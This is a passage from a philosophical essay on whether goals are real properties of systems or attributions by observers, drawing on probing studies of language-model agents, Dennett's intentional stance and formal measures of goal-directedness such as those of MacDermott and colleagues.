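One of their results favours this second interpretation. When the replacement numbers came from a maze with cheese far from the top right corner, the agent ignored the place they indicated, just as it often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner. If the numbers had specified a destination, we would expect the agent to try to get there. This isn't conclusive, because a stronger goal of reaching the corner might have outweighed a weak goal of reaching that place. A clearer test would give the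 information a second use, as in the thermostat whose sensor also controlled an alarm. If the network also had to report where the cheese was, an edit that redirected the agent without changing the report would be better evidence of a goal.

### Reading plans from a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for information about goals and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They ask it to reach a marked goal square on a square grid, between 7 and 15 squares wide, one move at a time. At every step, they give it a text map of the whole grid.

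The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model wasn't relying on a fixed tendency like the maze network's preference for one corner.

A further test resembles the experiments in which pressing a lever stops producing food. In grids where the model needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal, it always succeeded. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association conflicts with the task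 in the prompt. If so, the model is a little like the person who flicks a broken light switch, although she has presumably flicked that same switch many times before.

They next trained probes, small separate networks that predict something from the numbers inside the model. One probe classified each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. It was right about 70 per cent of the time and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. A simpler, linear probe was right less than 40 per cent of the time, so the information isn't in an easily readable form.

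Arghal and colleagues use these reconstructed maps to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. They infer that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, as when the woman mistook her keys for her husband's. This is plausible, but a wrong move could also look right on an inaccurate map by chance. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, and misplacing the agent or the goal by a square or two can change which two they are. It would help to know how many of the wrong moves would count as right on a map with random errors of the same size. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real map better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent.

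Another probe had to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Arghal and colleagues trained it on 3,000 routes and tested it on 300 others, comparing it with random guessing among four directions, which gets the first N moves right with probability 0.25ᴺ. The best probe worked as follows:

| | First move right | First five moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model reasons about its move | 41.5% | 7.3% |
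| After it reasons | 66.5% | less than 7.3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0.1% |

The probe does far better than random guessing over five moves, but guessing is too low a standard if we want evidence of a plan. Routes through a grid contain many straight stretches. Suppose a probe could detect only the first move, with 41.5 per cent accuracy, and predicted the same move four more times. If the model repeats its previous move 65 per cent of the time, this probe would get all five moves right about

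0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.074,

or 7.4 per cent of the time, without any information about later moves. Predicting all the moves at once stops the probe from building each prediction on the last, but it doesn't prevent this, because the probe can still give the same answer ten times. We would need to compare it with a guesser who knows how routes usually go, or look only at routes that turn a corner early on.

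Even a much more accurate probe would show only that the information was present. To test whether the model used it, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal numbers with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in one layer, at the text positions their probes read, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the numbers in every layer at once, either at the positions of the map or just before the model gave its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the map is much like showing it a different map. Arghal and colleagues accept that they haven't established a causal link.

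### Why decoding isn't enough

Decoding can't show that a state is a goal, because the experimenter chooses the probe's labels. Arghal and colleagues' probe finds the goal square in the same way that it finds the walls, and nobody thinks the model is trying to reach the walls. If we told the model to stay as far from the marked square as possible, it would still need the square's location, so a probe could presumably still find it. The label "goal" would still identify the right square, but it would misdescribe what the model was doing, because reaching the square would now count as failure.

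Decoding a plan has a similar limitation. An observer could predict a marble's whole path into a bowl from its position and speed, but the marble has no plan. A probe that predicts a system's next ten moves may likewise be using the causes of those moves, which need not include a representation of the goal.

Changing a state is more informative than decoding it, but the maze network shows that even this isn't always enough. We would have better evidence of a goal if changing the state made the system pursue a different outcome and find suitable means to it, while its information about the world stayed the same.

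An experiment on rhyming comes close to this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". They found activity associated with the word "rabbit" inside the model before it began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity associated with "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this didn't rhyme.

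The altered state can't have been a mistaken representation of text already on the page, because the model hadn't written the second line yet. Altering it also changed the words leading up to the end of the line, not only the last word. If replacing the state makes the model write whatever will bring about the new ending, the state functions as an intention. It can also be called a prediction of how the line will end, as one might expect in a model that learned by predicting text, which makes it much like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

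## Are goals in the system or in an observer's description of it?

If we can call the same state in a language model an intention or a prediction, perhaps the choice of word is up to us. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view about goals in general. He thought that a system has beliefs and goals if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it had them.

### The intentional stance

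*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* summarises Dennett's three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics to work out how far a thermostat's metal strip bends in cold air. From the design stance, we assume that each part does what it is for, so the strip measures the temperature and the switch starts the heating. From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as a rational agent that wants the room to be at 20 °C, believes the room is colder, and so turns on the heating. Dennett suggests moving from one stance to the next only if this makes our predictions more accurate or easier to make.

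By this standard, a falling stone has no goal. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already predict its whole path. A Go-playing program is at the other extreme. Its mechanism is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can predict a lot about its play by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works.

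This seems to make goals depend on how clever the observer is. A being that could track every molecule in a woman's body could predict where she would look for her keys without supposing that she wanted them. It would be strange if she had no goal when this being was watching. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a complete list of the details, whether or not anyone uses that description. A row of a thousand tiles that alternate between black and white has a pattern even if nobody notices it. The being could calculate separately what the woman would do if the coat were empty, if the fridge were locked, or if her husband handed her the keys. But "she wants her keys" covers all these cases, and would do so even if nobody had thought of it.

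More than one pattern may be real, though. Dennett accepted that two interpretations might predict someone's behaviour equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. Perhaps this is true of a cat at an empty mousehole, which could be described as after a mouse or after a bird. It is harder to accept for the woman, who can tell us that she is looking for her keys and not her umbrella. Dennett could answer that her report is more behaviour for an interpretation to predict.

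### Projecting goals onto nature

Okasha also considers projectivism, the view that we project goals onto processes rather than discover them there. On this view, a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the immune system's production of T cells have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke in us. Each reminds us of someone consciously aiming at a result, or of something that a person designed to reach one.

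He gives three reasons for taking this view seriously. First, biologists use the word "function" all the time but seldom describe things as goal-directed, though neuroscientists and psychologists do. Second, the processes that philosophers call goal-directed vary widely, from the division of an embryo's cells to writing an article. Third, psychological experiments suggest that from an early age people tend to see purposes where there are none.

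None of these reasons for doubt is conclusive. Biologists could study goal-directed processes without calling them that. Goal-directed systems could be very different and still have something important in common, as water clocks and quartz clocks do, although someone has to say what it is. People tend to see goals where there are none, as they see faces in clouds, but this doesn't show that nothing has a goal. The bias does weaken one kind of evidence. Mayr and Nagel tested their theories against cases in which they thought a goal was obviously present, such as the tadpole, and the bias might explain why it seemed obvious.

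This kind of projectivism allows that the woman really has a goal. It compares the tadpole with someone who really does have a goal in mind, so it assumes that some goals are real. Dennett makes no exception for people. Okasha reports that the ethologist David McFarland went further than either, holding that even human behaviour isn't really goal-directed and that natural selection has programmed us to believe it is.

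Evolutionary biologists often deliberately project goals onto organisms. They say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them, or that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead. The bee doesn't really want anything, and her "goal" is only the function of what she does. Okasha thinks this way of speaking can be useful even if it isn't literally true, because treating an organism as though it were pursuing its own fitness expresses the fact that its traits mostly evolved to serve a single end. Talk of functions leaves this out because it deals with traits one at a time.

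The description can also fail. When a parasite called the liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle, but not the ant. A biologist who treated the ant as a single agent pursuing its own fitness would misunderstand this behavior. So how well a projected goal fits depends on facts about evolution, and Okasha says that the projection can capture a "real pattern". But that pattern is in the functions of the ant's traits, and it doesn't establish whether the ant itself has a goal.

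### Goals that fit any behaviour

Attributing goals would tell us nothing if we could do it equally well for everything. Decision theorists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives a number to each possible course of events, and they say that a rational agent maximises the expected value of this number. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* reports an argument by Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We only have to give 1 to whatever the system does, whether the system is a person or a stone, and 0 to everything else. If the woman trips on the stairs at noon, we can give 1 to the course of events in which she trips at noon, and tripping then maximises her utility.

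A common reply is that this utility function is too complicated to be a good explanation. It has to list everything the system does, so we can't write it down until we have seen the behaviour, and then it predicts nothing new. "She wants her keys" is much shorter and lets us predict what she will do next. Dennett's theory already allows for this, because he requires an explanation by goals to be better than a mechanical one, not merely possible.

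Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem if agents can make mistakes. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which says what it wants, and a planner p, which turns what it wants into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases and errors. The agent's policy is then

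π = p(R).

Suppose we know the whole policy, including what the woman would do in situations that never arise. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces one from the other. For example, her policy is compatible with each of these descriptions:

- She wants her keys and searches for them sensibly, with some lapses.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
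- She wants nothing, and would behave in the same way whatever she wanted.
- She wants *not* to have her keys, and her planning is so perverse that she usually does the opposite of what would serve her goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description of a person's goals and planning by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every description has to let us work out what she does, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. A description in which she wants nothing, or wants only to do what she does, is hardly longer than that program. A sensible description also has to separate her wishes from her lapses, which they argue makes it longer. Reversing both what she wants and how she plans gives a perverse description about as short as the sensible one.

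This also weakens the reply to Shah. His utility function needn't be a long list. We could say that it assigns 1 to whatever a sensible person would do if she wanted her keys, which is hardly longer than saying that she wants her keys.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a limitation of their result. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible description was a single symbol. They therefore claim only that the result holds for reasonable languages, which have no generally accepted definition. But if they are right, we need some assumption about people's wishes or planning that we can't get from behaviour alone.

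Looking inside the system might help. If we found the negative values that Wei Dai's blue-shooting robot gives to blue cells, we could reject the description on which it wants nothing. We couldn't yet reject the perverse description, on which the robot loves blue, higher numbers mean worse outcomes, and it always makes the worst choice. To reject that one too, we have to assume that a state counts as wanting something only if it normally helps bring that thing about. This assumption seems to be part of what we mean by a goal, rather than a bias we project onto the robot.

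### Three tests for a thermostat

Several researchers have tried to replace our judgements about goals with calculations. Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation. A device responds to its inputs according to a rule, while an agent does what best serves some goal, perhaps with occasional errors. If we start by thinking that the two are equally likely,

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

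where A is the average probability that the agent explanations gave to the behaviour, and D is the average for the device explanations.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices responded only to what was directly in front of them and to their own last move, and their agents wanted to reach a balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, it counted as a device. The last result depends partly on which goals they included. We might say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but they considered only goals of reaching a balloon.

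Orseau and colleagues say that a thermostat is on the borderline between a device and an agent. The device description, "heat the room if it is colder than the setting", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room close to the setting". If both also predict the same switching, the probability that the thermostat is an agent stays at one half however long we watch it.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way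 a quarter of the time. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the ice got worse and the mouse slid the wrong way three quarters of the time, it would have a better chance of reaching the cheese by setting off to the left. A mouse that had learned about the ice and wanted the cheese would change direction.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about programs that learn from reward. A program that has finished training generally won't adapt, but training would have produced a different program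 if the program's actions had led to different results. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

This may credit the thermostat with someone else's goal. The engineer's missile pursued a bus while its designer wanted it to destroy tanks, so we can't assume that a product shares the goal of the process that made it. We could also easily build a thermostat that passed the test by itself, by adding a circuit that reversed the switch whenever heating seemed to make the room colder. This thermostat would adapt to the cooler, but it seems only slightly closer to wanting a warm room than the original.

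MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. Roughly, the score is how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it has a goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, it is the average value of

ln p − ln(1/n),

where p is the probability that the goal led us to expect for the option the system actually chose. We don't have to suppose that the system is good at pursuing its goal. We consider every level of competence, assume that the system is otherwise as random as possible, and use the level that predicts best. If a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is

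0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

If it always goes towards the cheese, its score is ln 2 (about 0.69), the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

We can score a thermostat in the same way. Suppose it turns the heater on or off once an hour, and the room ends the hour close to 20 °C only if the heater is on when the room starts cold and off when it starts warm. A thermostat that always gets this right scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. If the heater breaks, the score drops to 0, even though the thermostat still signals for heat. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can score more than 0 for a goal it can't affect. A thermostat wired backwards also scores 0.69, because we can predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming it always makes the wrong choice. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make such scores negative.

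In the room with iced pipes, the heater is always on, and if it were off on a freezing day the room would fall to 0 °C. Staying on is always the best choice for someone who wants a warm room, so the heater scores 0.69 if we count being off as one of its options. If the heater has no switch, we might say that it has only one option, and then it scores 0. The heater does the same thing in both cases, so the scores differ only because we listed different options for it.

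MacDermott and colleagues recognise that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Anything that behaves predictably gets the highest score for the goal of doing what it does, which is Shah's construction again. They say that scoring a language model on the text it writes therefore wouldn't be very informative. They recommend treating the score as a measure of how much evidence we have that a system is goal-directed. One of their experiments supports this. In a small grid, they extended the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction and scored a player who always made the best moves. The player's score fell as the goal became easier, because more ways of playing would have succeeded. The player was still pursuing the goal just as much, but reaching it was weaker evidence of that.

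### Can behaviour or probes settle the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internals. They say their example of a mouse in a grid without cheese shows that, on MacDermott and colleagues' definition, every agent is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But the mouse's score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard admit this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But if all behaviour scores 0, then on this definition none of it is goal-directed towards the cheese. The definition's real problem is that it gives 0 even to a mouse that *is* looking for cheese, as it would to the woman if her keys were on the bus.

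They also point out that we can describe goals more or less precisely. A tennis player might be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin, and her play may not tell us which. This is a good reason not to expect every goal to have a single correct description. Some descriptions are still better than others, since we can be sure that she isn't trying to lose.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that systems can affect each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too long to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for any measure of this kind. But as they say themselves, being unable to measure something in a given model doesn't show that it is absent.

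Rajcic and Søgaard's argument against looking for goals inside a system is partly experimental. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained probes to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard instead trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, and then trained probes to identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in networks.

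However, a network's weights determine how it sorts the points. If the two tasks need different answers, we could run the network on examples of both to find out which task it had learned. So the weights contain this information, but the probes failed to extract it. It is also doubtful whether a network that only sorts points into groups has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard have better arguments against a universal goal detector. Two systems might have the same goal but realise it through quite different internal states. And part of what makes something a system's goal may be outside the system, as when a mouse searches for something yellow and the yellow thing is cheese. But neither argument rules out finding out how a particular system works and what its states are connected to.

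They conclude that measures of goal-directedness measure only how well a model fits a system. Even if that is right, the fit isn't a matter of opinion. Once we have chosen the variables and the options, the thermostat scores 0.69 whoever does the calculation. Similarly, a passenger is at rest relative to her train and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes a view of this kind about agency. The comparison with speed may not hold completely, though. Physicists have no reason to prefer the train to the track, but we might have reason to prefer one description of a system's goal, for instance because it corresponds to a state that produces the behaviour.

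### What the observer chooses

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues that observers create goals by deciding where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. She counts a process as goal-directed if many different starting states lead to a few final ones. Her example is a gas in two chambers joined by a small door. A demon watches the molecules and opens the door only for those moving left. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up in the left chamber, so we could say that the gas has the goal of shrinking. But the demon remembers where each molecule came from. If we include the demon and its memory in the system, different starting states lead to different final states, and the process no longer counts as goal-directed.

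An observer can draw the boundary around the gas, but how well this works depends on what the demon does. The demon makes all the gas's adjustments, just as the boy in Frankfurt's example moves the spider's legs with strings. Samengo herself notes that if the demon stopped working at weekends, an observer who thought the gas wanted to shrink would make bad predictions on those days. Some boundaries are therefore better than others.

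Virgo and colleagues' paper, like *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), is part of an effort to turn Dennett's idea into mathematics. In the theorem they prove about regulators, the observer chooses the good set, the states that count as success. The observer might be a robot's designer, whose specification includes the good set, or a biologist, who uses it to represent what she knows or suspects about an organism's evolution.

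The observer can choose any good set, but can't choose whether the system stays inside it. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 21 °C is a good regulator if the good set is 19 to 25 °C or 0 to 100 °C, but not if it is 30 to 35 °C. Virgo and colleagues therefore say, citing Dennett, that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

The theorem doesn't show that the range is "observer-chosen" in the stronger sense that nothing in the world favours 19 to 25 °C over 0 to 100 °C. A theorem about rectangles holds for sides of any length, but that doesn't let us decide how long a particular table is. Virgo and colleagues' examples suggest that observers often have reasons for their choice. A robot's designer knows what she wants it to do, and a biologist could be wrong about how an organism evolved.

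Those reasons concern what the robot or the organism is *for*, which may differ from what it is trying to do. The woman looking for her keys doesn't need a designer or a biologist to say what counts as success. If an observer decided that her goal was to visit every room in the house, she would prove the observer wrong by visiting them all, not finding her keys, and starting again in the hall.
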